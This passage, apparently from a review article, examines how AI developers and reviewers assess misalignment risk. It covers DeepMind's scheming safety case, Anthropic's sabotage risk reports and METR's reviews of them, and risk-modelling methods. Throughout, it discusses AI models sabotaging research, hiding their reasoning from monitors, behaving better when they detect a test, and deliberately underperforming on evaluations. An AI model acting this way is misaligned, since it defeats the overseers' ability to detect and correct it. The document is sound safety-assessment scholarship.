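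The accidents weaken the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They also weaken the inference DeepMind drew from it, that a misaligned AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans. They do not affect the test results or the premise that a misaligned model needs situational awareness. DeepMind could therefore still reach its conclusion without the stealth inference, provided the tests show that the model lacks situational awareness.

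An example with invented numbers shows how much the lost premise matters. Suppose the tests make us 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and, independently, 80% confident that it lacks awareness. How far they rule out severe harm depends on what such harm requires:

| What severe harm requires | What the tests must show | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both abilities, as DeepMind claimed | At least one is missing | 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% |
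| Awareness only | Awareness is missing | 80% |
| Either ability | Both are missing | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% |
| Neither ability | Nothing these tests measure | No support |

The test results are the same in every row. If the two accidents are good counterexamples, DeepMind's figure falls from 96% to 80%, because DeepMind loses its backup. The reviewers thought that either ability might be enough for severe harm, and recommended that DeepMind argue that both are missing. They also objected to the premise about awareness, because the papers DeepMind cited show at most that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, not that severe harm requires at least a basic level of it.

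The accidents are imperfect counterexamples. DeepMind's safety case never defines severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion. CrowdStrike's outage meets the reviewers' threshold, but it might not meet a definition DeepMind gave elsewhere, which requires an incident to "significantly harm humanity".

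Both were also accidents, whereas DeepMind was considering sabotage. They show that a single approved change can do enormous damage, but a saboteur must also make the change look innocent, and it isn't obvious how much skill that takes. DeepMind needed evidence on this point, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy, with no worked examples, case studies or data. The accidents show that DeepMind hadn't ruled out sabotage by a clumsy AI, though they don't prove that such an AI could sabotage a company. The reviewers' wording is about as cautious.

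Following Bloomfield and Rushby, the reviewers then asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the stealth of top humans on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. They reached the same verdicts on awareness. They did not assign probabilities because these would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who did this part found it a useful discipline, but said its results did not directly help the review.

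### How much the list contributed

The reviewers found the accidents by looking for exceptions to a stated premise, which is an ordinary search for defeaters, so the list of pathways doesn't account for everything they found. After a first reading they had already noted, among other doubts, that a model needs no stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. They could see the weak premise from the start because DeepMind had put it in writing.

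The list added the two pathways that require neither stealth nor awareness. They damage the broad claim more than the accidents do, because no result on tests of those abilities could rule them out. This supports Touzet and colleagues' argument that a safety case doesn't by default explore every pathway. The support isn't independent, though, because Henry Papadatos, who co-wrote that paper, helped conceive the review.

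DeepMind may also have meant the safety case as a research exercise. The company cited it in the published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to use the model, but they judged it by the standard for such a decision. If it was research, their complaints that it sets no numerical targets for risk and doesn't specify how rigorous the evidence must be are much weaker, but the objection to the stealth premise still applies.

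The reviewers also had a method to promote, and some of the faults they listed are breaches of their framework's rules, such as attaching evidence to a claim without an argument in between. They deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends, so a long list of faults is unsurprising. They could criticise the safety case only because DeepMind had published it, and they were fair about that context. They called the case unusually explicit, praised DeepMind for publishing it together with its tests, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field.

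Google has since let outsiders examine this kind of risk more directly. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot exercise on the dangers of AI agents that developers use internally. The exercise led to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models.

### A robot maker borrows the argument

In August 2026, two of the review's authors and four colleagues tried to use DeepMind's argument in a different setting. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes a hypothetical company, RobotCorp, that makes robots to work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent to write code for its products and has to decide whether that is safe. The team used DeepMind's safety case as a ready-made component, the way a carmaker might use a supplier's safety case for the brakes.

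The component did not fit as it was. The team withdrew the premise about oversight that the April review had criticised and replaced it with controls that included RobotCorp's ability to take the agent out of service if it misbehaved. The team then had to deal with three timing problems: the delay between noticing a problem and responding, the growth of the AI's abilities while the safety case is in force, and code already inside products that RobotCorp has shipped. Switching off the agent does not change the code in robots that customers already have, which would be easy to miss in an argument about a model.

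The study mainly aimed to find out whether the people who approve a system understand it. The researchers worry that developers under time pressure, perhaps using AI to write the documents, could produce a coherent safety case that nobody has properly understood. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They devised tests for this but haven't yet tried them on anyone. They did find that preparing the justification changed RobotCorp's design and the decision itself, which suggests that the work was more than paperwork, although RobotCorp was fictional and the researchers played all the roles.

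They chose scheming as the pathway to study because DeepMind's safety case and the April review already existed. That is reasonable for trying out a method. But a real robot maker that did the same would be choosing which dangers to examine based on the documents available, even though an unintentional programming error might injure more people than a scheming AI.

### Anthropic's list, and METR's verdict on it

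Anthropic had already built a safety argument around a list of pathways in its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). Sabotage here means actions the model takes by itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025).

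The report starts with three general claims: Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, it can't reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next. These claims alone would have made an argument much like DeepMind's, but Anthropic decided they were not sufficient and went through nine pathways to see how far the claims held for each.

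For every pathway, Anthropic estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest step would be, then rated each reason for reassurance as strong, moderate or weak. This showed that the general claims give good reassurance about plans that need long, reliable and secret work, but much less about single acts. Leaking confidential information, for example, would take one simple act, so the model's weakness at complex tasks gives little reassurance. Anthropic was least able to rule out that pathway, though it considered it the furthest removed from catastrophe.

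Anthropic calls its nine pathways "sufficiently representative" rather than complete, meaning that a strong case against each one would give fairly high assurance overall. The pathways end in intermediate outcomes, such as sabotaged safety research, and Anthropic expects nearly all the risk in question to pass through one of these or something similar enough for the same safeguards to work. Its argument depends on this claim about all routes to harm, just as DeepMind's depends on the claim that every route needs two abilities. A critic can test either claim by looking for a route that doesn't fit, but Anthropic's list of nine concrete events gives the critic more to compare a route with.

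Anthropic's report concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its authors did not try to agree on a probability because they thought the pathways were too poorly understood. The report is therefore a safety case organised by pathway, with no risk quantification.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives separate verdicts on each of the report's nine pathways and on whether low risk on all nine would mean low risk overall. METR agreed with the report on every point. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and Anthropic's revisions helped to reduce these to 3 and 9.

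METR could also ask Anthropic questions, which the April team mostly could not, and its questions exposed a possible error that no reader of the published document could have discovered. Anthropic at first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave its bad intentions out of what it writes, where monitors would look for them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

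By March 2026 Anthropic had written a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It listed eight pathways, which no longer included the leak of confidential information, the one Anthropic had been least able to rule out the year before. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the list was good enough and agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. METR was less satisfied with the evidence. Anthropic relied on tests of the model's goals and behaviour to assess three of the pathways: deliberately poor work on safety research, poisoned training data for later models, and sabotage of government decisions. METR thought these tests might not be sensitive enough, partly because a model may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. A single faulty test could make Anthropic wrong about all three pathways, even though they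 seem unrelated.

Listing pathways also doesn't improve the evidence about any of them. Anthropic's main evidence on how much Opus 4.6 could do by itself was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought better tools could turn it into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after someone followed up. METR also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks offer some reassurance about frequent problems, but rare ones can take much longer to appear, as with the Nimrod aircraft, which flew for 30 years before its fire.

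METR's separate verdict on coverage is the part of its reviews closest to what the April team did, but METR started from Anthropic's list and judged whether it was sufficient. The April reviewers advise making one's own list before looking at the developer's, because it is hard to think of what is missing from a list one has just read. Two of their own four pathways, over-reliance on AI and an employee's mistake, can cause harm even if the model has no bad intentions. Neither appears on Anthropic's lists, because Anthropic limited its reports to misaligned actions. METR's agreement that the lists are sufficient applies only within that limit.

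METR (2026) found a missing pathway in Anthropic's work on another subject, the danger that AI takes over the work of AI research. METR objected that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up this research substantially before it can do all of it. As with the help desk in the payment fraud example, evidence that full automation is far away would not have addressed this pathway.

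Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 deals with omissions more openly. It splits the expected harm from misalignment into a part that passes through eight listed pathways and a part that doesn't, and argues separately that each is low. The second part serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's line for "other" scenarios and is just as hard to estimate. The argument that it is small depends mostly on how carefully Anthropic looked for pathways. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not.

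In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". It cited a series of recent cybersecurity incidents, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

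## What a combined method would need, as seen in 2026

The outside reviewers of 2026 examined pathways and arguments but assigned almost no probabilities. SaferAI's cyberattack estimates included probabilities but couldn't settle whether a particular model was safe to release. Doing both jobs would require a nearly complete list of pathways, a way to handle steps that tend to succeed or fail together, and a way to check the numbers. Jackson and colleagues discussed these needs with 22 experts at a workshop and published the results in September 2026. The team knows the subject well but is not neutral, because some of its members designed the two estimation methods it compares.

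### A floor and a ceiling for the risk

A risk model made of selected scenarios, such as SaferAI's nine out of 560, tends to give only a lower bound on the risk. But if the estimates for the included pathways are too high, the excess may outweigh the risk from the omitted ones, and the total can't then be treated as either a lower or an upper bound.

A claim of safety needs an upper bound on the risk, which can come from a step that every pathway shares. Suppose the listed routes from the office assistant to payment fraud add up to a yearly risk of 0.0003 per customer, and identity checks and monitoring keep the yearly chance that a criminal targeting that customer gets any useful help from the assistant to at most 0.0008. The assistant can't contribute to a fraud without giving such help, so the risk lies between 0.0003 and 0.0008, however many routes the analyst has missed. If the board's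 limit is 0.001, the company can release the assistant. If the upper bound were 0.005, the company couldn't tell whether the risk was within the limit. A combined method could therefore take its lower bound from the scenarios and its upper bound from the kind of argument that safety-case writers make.

Where no such shared step exists, the list of scenarios has to be good. Cybersecurity has the best starting point, MITRE ATT&CK, which is the catalogue of attackers' methods that SaferAI used. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control over AI, and they consider coverage incomplete even for cyberattacks. They also found no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient.

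Biologists have a way of dealing with a similar problem, which is counting the fish in a lake they can't drain. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many fish in a second catch carry marks. Two teams of assessors could do the same with pathways. If one team lists 20, the other lists 15 without seeing the first list, and 12 pathways appear on both, the estimated total is

$$\frac{20 \times 15}{12} = 25$$

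The teams have found 23 routes between them, so about two are missing. This estimate will be too low if the teams think alike, since both will then miss the same obscure routes, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the missing routes are. But a small overlap between the two lists would be a sign that the search had stopped too early, which nobody could tell from a single list.

### Five parameters, ten pairs

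An estimate also depends on how its parameters are related. A risk model with $n$ parameters has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or 10 for five parameters and 45 for ten. Most analysts assume the parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, because AI abilities tend to improve together. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so both steps become easier at once.

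Asking experts about every pair of factors would take a lot of work. SaferAI's experts each gave 50 answers, for ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Asking about each pair at each level would have added 225 questions. The answers might also not be useful, since the experts already found single factors hard to estimate. Workshop participants doubted that more complex models are justified when data are this poor, because the extra detail can make a result look more accurate than it is.

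A simpler solution is to model the common cause. If ten steps all get easier as the AI improves, the analyst can link each step to one variable for the AI's ability, which takes 10 links instead of the 45 needed to link every pair. This misses other connections, such as two defences that run on the same software, but the analyst can add those where there is a specific reason to.

At a minimum, an assessor could report the total twice, once assuming independence and once assuming the strongest dependence that seems plausible. If both totals lead to the same decision, nobody needs to study the pairs further.

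### A network of three nodes

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposed a tool that handles common causes well. Its review of AI companies' cyber thresholds found them full of undefined words like "meaningful" and "significant". Few companies offered anything measurable, though the developer Magic set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI once proposed a doubling of attackers' productivity as a threshold but later dropped it.

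The authors wanted to replace such wording with the probability that AI has pushed a risk past a stated limit. They suggested calculating it with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow shows that one variable influences another. Each node has a table of probabilities, with a row for each combination of states of the nodes that point to it. When the analyst enters new evidence at one node, the network recalculates the probabilities at the others.

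They sketched a network for phishing (fraudulent messages) but did not fit it to data. A version with three nodes is small enough to work through by hand. The nodes are whether a capable AI wrote the message, whether the message gets past the email filter, and whether the employee clicks the link. AI authorship influences the other two.

In an experiment they cite, 54% of recipients clicked on links in messages from a fully automated AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The filter's figures below are invented:

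| Who wrote the message | Gets past the filter | Employee clicks if it does | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 40% | 54% | 21.6% |
| No AI | 10% | 12% | 1.2% |

If AI writes half of all phishing messages, the chance that a message leads to a click is

$$0.5 \times 0.216 + 0.5 \times 0.012 = 0.114$$

An analyst who ignored the common cause would multiply the share of messages that get past the filter (a quarter) by the average click rate (33%) and get 8.3%. The true figure is higher because most of the messages that reach employees are AI-written, and these are also the most convincing.

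Suppose a regulator calls the risk intolerable when more than 15% of phishing messages lead to a click. With these figures, that happens once AI writes about 68% of the messages. The regulator can then monitor that share, whereas a phrase like "meaningful uplift" gives it no specific quantity to monitor. If AI came to write 90% of the messages, the click rate would be 19.6%, and a better filter that let through half as many messages would lower it to 9.8%. The network can also be used to work backwards from a click, giving a 95% chance that AI wrote the message.

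How much AI increases clicks depends heavily on the baseline. Human experts in the same experiment did about as well as the AI, so 12% is the right baseline only for criminals who would otherwise have sent ordinary phishing. A skilled fraudster would save time rather than get more clicks, and this network has no node for time.

SaferAI's six-step method traces particular attacks through to a loss in dollars, so it suits someone who wants to know how much damage to expect or which step of an attack to block. A threshold network has less detail about each attack, but it can show whether several trends together are approaching a limit. It can also include defences, which SaferAI held fixed. However, its arrows can't form a loop, so it can't directly show attackers changing their methods because the filter improved, and filter makers then responding. An analyst could add a separate set of nodes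 for each month, but would then have far more probabilities to estimate. A node's probability table also doubles in length with each yes-or-no influence, so a node with ten influences needs 1,024 rows.

The methods are compatible, and SaferAI's attack steps could form one part of a larger network. So far, though, SaferAI has published estimates that people can criticise, while the threshold network is only an illustration. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a standard way to turn test results into the probabilities the network needs. SaferAI relied on experts' judgement for this step.

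### Testing a forecast of something that has never happened

Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe risk against historical records, as an insurer can with a model of flood risk. Waiting for a catastrophe to provide the data would defeat the purpose of assessing the risk. The workshop's participants did not resolve this problem, but they suggested ways to test parts of a risk model.

The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial of the kind Murray and colleagues recommend. Modellers can then use the results to improve their estimates. Such trials are becoming more important because, as criminals build AI into everything they do, attacks without AI will become too rare or too hard to recognise to serve as a baseline. Jackson and colleagues expect that trials with recruited volunteers may eventually be the only way to measure uplift.

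Sensitivity analysis shows which parts most need testing. In the phishing network, suppose the share of AI-written messages that get past the filter could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The overall click rate could then be anywhere from 6% to 16.8%, either below or above the regulator's limit. If the click rate for messages written without AI could be anywhere from 6% to 24%, the overall rate only ranges from 11.1% to 12%. A trial of the filter would therefore be much more useful than another survey of ordinary phishing. But sensitivity analysis can't find a missing pathway, so a model that omits the help desk may still look stable.

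Jackson and colleagues also suggest asking whether a network, given only earlier data, would have predicted a later event. One of their examples is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work for a Chinese state-sponsored group. The test is too easy to pass unless the person setting the probabilities doesn't know the outcome.

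Another option is to compare several models. Suppose one team expects $40 million of damage a year and another expects $400 million, but both find that a better filter would help more than staff training. A company choosing between the filter and the training could act on that agreement without knowing which total is right, but a regulator with a limit of $100 million would need to know whether the damage exceeds it. Agreement is also weak evidence if the teams used the same incident reports or asked the same language model to play the experts.

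Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well, and the workshop report recommends a similar approach for AI. This would be difficult because AI risk models have no record of predictions to base the weights on. For now, the spread between models is probably more informative than any weighted average.

Using language models to estimate AI risk raises a further problem, because the models are themselves examples of the technology being assessed. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models might recognise such an assessment and bias their answers. They still want researchers to keep testing the approach, because so few people understand both AI and the danger being assessed.

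Risk models also go out of date. Workshop participants wanted modellers to keep a register of their assumptions, with the evidence for each, and to revise the model whenever an assumption fails or a much more capable AI appears, rather than only once a year. GPT-6.2 Astra's success against a hardened network would call for such a revision. Few organisations have the staff to update their models this often, and participants feared that the field was too poorly funded to follow new risks.

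### How results would pass from one method to another

In a combined method, the pathways and estimates become evidence in a safety case. Jackson and colleagues see the risk model as the source of that evidence and the safety case as the argument that connects the evidence to a decision. For the office assistant, the map would support the claim that the company has found nearly all the routes to payment fraud, and the estimate would support the claim that the combined risk from those routes is within the board's limit. The company would need a separate claim about the routes nobody has found, supported by evidence about the ceiling.

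Whether a risk estimate meets a limit can depend on which number the estimators report. If they put the yearly risk at 0.0008 on average, with a plausible range from 0.0002 to 0.004, and the limit is 0.001, the average is within the limit but the top of the range exceeds it. Jackson and colleagues suggest that decisions about limits may need cautious upper estimates, while rougher figures may be enough for choosing between safeguards. The same risk model could therefore be good enough for choosing a filter but not for approving a release.

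Touzet and colleagues use a scale from the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell that describes how much an assessor can reveal about uncertainty. At the lowest level, the assessor only names the hazard. The next levels are the worst case, a plausible upper limit, a single best estimate and a curve of possible losses. The top level is the family of curves that Kaplan and Garrick recommended, which also shows how unsure the assessor is. Touzet and colleagues want assessors to aim for the upper levels in high-stakes decisions about AI. SaferAI's own cyberattack results are ranges for average damage, so they don't reach the top level.

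Information also has to travel the other way. When a reviewer raises a defeater, someone has to decide which part of the work it affects:

| Objection to the assistant's safety case | What has to change |
|---|---|
| A criminal could go through the help desk | The map needs another pathway |
| The clerks in the trial were unusually alert | An estimated probability is too low |
| One trick defeats both the filter and the monitor | The estimate needs a link between two steps |
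| The monitoring contract ends in March | The safety case needs a shorter period of validity |

The top claim then has no support until the new total is ready. Without this return to the estimate, the writer might answer the help-desk objection with a sentence in the safety case but still leave that route out of the estimate. Anthropic's sabotage reports come fairly close to the full cycle, since METR's questions led the company to investigate again and revise its text. But Anthropic gave the pathways in its pilot report no probabilities, so it had no total to recalculate.

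### Failures that are not random

Some critics think much of this borrowed arithmetic doesn't suit AI. Khlaaf made one of the clearest objections in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits before most of the AI risk models existed. Engineers calculate hardware reliability from measured rates of random failure, such as how often a type of part breaks down. Software fails systematically, meaning that the same mistake produces the same failure whenever the right conditions occur, until someone changes the design. Counting failures does little to reveal the mistake, so Khlaaf considers hardware methods such as fault trees unsuitable for AI.

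Suppose a filter stops 999 out of 1,000 fraudulent requests in a test. If its failures were random, a criminal would need about 1,000 attempts on average to get one request through. But the one failure may have come from a particular phrasing. A criminal who discovers that phrasing can succeed every time, and so can everyone the criminal tells. The failure rate in the test, though accurate, therefore can't be used to predict how often the filter would fail in an attack.

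The objection applies most strongly to putting that 0.1% straight into a fault tree. It applies less to a probability meant as a degree of belief, because an assessor can estimate the chance that somebody will discover the phrasing this year without assuming that the filter fails at random. SaferAI asked its experts questions of roughly this kind. But such estimates rest on judgement, whereas the reactor analysts' figures for pumps and valves were persuasive because they rested on measured failures.

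Khlaaf still uses numbers, and her method rates a hazard by multiplying its probability by its severity. She wants the assessor to begin by defining the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. Makers of self-driving cars call this an operational design domain. A car may be safe on a motorway in clear weather but not in a city or in a storm. In her view, nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable use, just as aviation authorities don't certify a generic aircraft for every purpose.

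This would make accidents much easier to cover, because an assessor could examine the assistant as a tool for processing invoices at verified firms. It would help less with misuse. Fraudsters don't respect the intended conditions, so the company would also have to enforce them, and the assessor would have to estimate how often enforcement fails.

### Guarantees for the gravest harms

One response to the uncertainty of AI risk probabilities is to stop relying on them where the harm would be worst. Touzet and colleagues argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to provide deterministic proof of safety against them. They support this with a survey of nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, all of which use some deterministic checks. Banks, for example, rely mainly on probabilities but also have to show regulators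 that they could survive a fixed scenario such as a severe recession.

The survey supports a weaker claim than the one they make. A reactor that can survive a broken pipe may still melt down for another reason, and a bank that passes its stress test may fail in a different crisis. But these checks ensure that safety in certain severe situations doesn't depend on somebody's estimate of how rare those situations are. That is a good reason to want such checks for AI, where the estimates are worse.

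Nobody can supply that proof for current AI. A nuclear designer can work from a short list of severe accidents because the plant has one purpose and obeys known physical laws. A general-purpose model has countless uses and may develop abilities its makers did not expect, so nobody can draw up a reliable list. It may also find a way around a safety rule, for example by following the wording while defeating the purpose. Nobody can test for a catastrophic loss of control by letting one happen, and nobody knows exactly which warning signs to measure instead.

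Khlaaf, who wrote independently of SaferAI, identified a deeper cause, which is that developers design how a model learns but not what it will learn. Engineers can predict how a valve will behave by examining its design, but a model's design reveals much less about its behaviour.

Touzet and colleagues therefore want urgent research into AI whose safety people can verify. One difficulty is that a proof shows only that a system meets a written requirement. Somebody would have to express "never helps anyone build a biological weapon" mathematically, which is hard because some of that help would look the same as an ordinary biology lesson.

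Guarantees about the equipment around a model are easier to obtain. Engineers can check that a firm's payment system accepts no commands from the assistant, as they would check any other software. If it accepts none, the assistant can't send money itself, whatever it has learned, though it could still write a letter that persuades a clerk to send it.

Touzet and colleagues expect risk models to become less useful once AI systems have mastered the available tests or deliberately underperform on them. They expect guarantees to become necessary at about the same level of AI ability. If no proof exists at that point, strictly requiring one amounts to a ban on building or releasing such systems. Touzet and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, and they leave policymakers to decide how much risk to tolerate.

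### What the rules require

Policymakers have so far asked for parts of a combined method. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, goes furthest. Companies that sign it agree to develop scenarios for each serious risk they identify. Under Measure 3.3, they must model the risk with methods that are at least state of the art, building on those scenarios and taking into account the information they have gathered. They then estimate the probability and severity of harm, in words or numbers.

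Before releasing a model, the company also sends the EU's AI Office a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it. The company therefore produces pathways, an estimate, an argument and something close to a list of defeaters.

The weak point is the decision about whether to release a model. Each company sets its own risk tiers for the main dangers. It must define them by what the model can do, and may add estimates of risk. It must also take its analysis into account and leave a safety margin for problems such as weak tests or safeguards that attackers get around. But a company can satisfy these measures without ever stating how likely a catastrophe would have to be before it held back a model.

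The code is also optional. Companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's powers to demand information or recall a model were due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

In the United States, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to publish their assessments and safeguards. In Jackson and colleagues' summary, the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This definition specifies a severity but no numerical likelihood, and a risk threshold needs both. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to adopt and disclose safety frameworks for severe harms, such as AI-assisted development of biological weapons,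 and to report critical safety incidents. Assessors could use these incident reports to find pathways to harm that they had missed.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 after a meeting with President Trump (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". An auditor can confirm that a company follows its own controls without finding out how much risk remains, so such audits don't replace a risk model.

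### Who sets the limit and who checks the work

Under the EU's code, the company that wants to sell a model also decides how much risk is acceptable, although it has to justify the decision. Jackson and colleagues point out that no statistical method can determine what risk is intolerable, because that is a choice for society. The people exposed to AI-assisted crime mostly haven't agreed to the risk, and public opinion may take a long time to change the safety standards. These are strong reasons to let a public body set the limit. Rasmussen's team likewise thought a broader part of society should set the limit for reactors.

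Touzet and colleagues describe a possible arrangement in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and a regulator compares the results with a limit it has set in advance. Some workshop participants also wanted developers to produce at least the first version, because they know their AI models best. Outsiders would then challenge or extend it with their own information. A regulator would need enough skilled staff to follow the argument. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

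Participants also thought that an organisation should not advise a developer on a model and later audit the same model. The Nimrod's independent adviser approved the safety case without having read the manufacturer's reports, which shows that formal independence is not enough. Jackson and colleagues suggest research on assigning auditors at random, since a company that chooses its own auditor can avoid the strict ones.

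Auditors need details that would be dangerous to publish. A precise account of how to attack a power grid, for example, could help an attacker. Workshop participants proposed publishing the general findings and sharing the sensitive scenarios and figures only with trusted bodies. They also suggested legal protection for developers who report a danger before they have a remedy, and a neutral organisation to collect such reports. NASA runs a similar system for aviation, which was set up because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators.

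It is still unclear who would qualify as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. She runs a company that sells AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer. But the White House accord relies partly on independent audits, so someone will have to decide who is qualified to do them.
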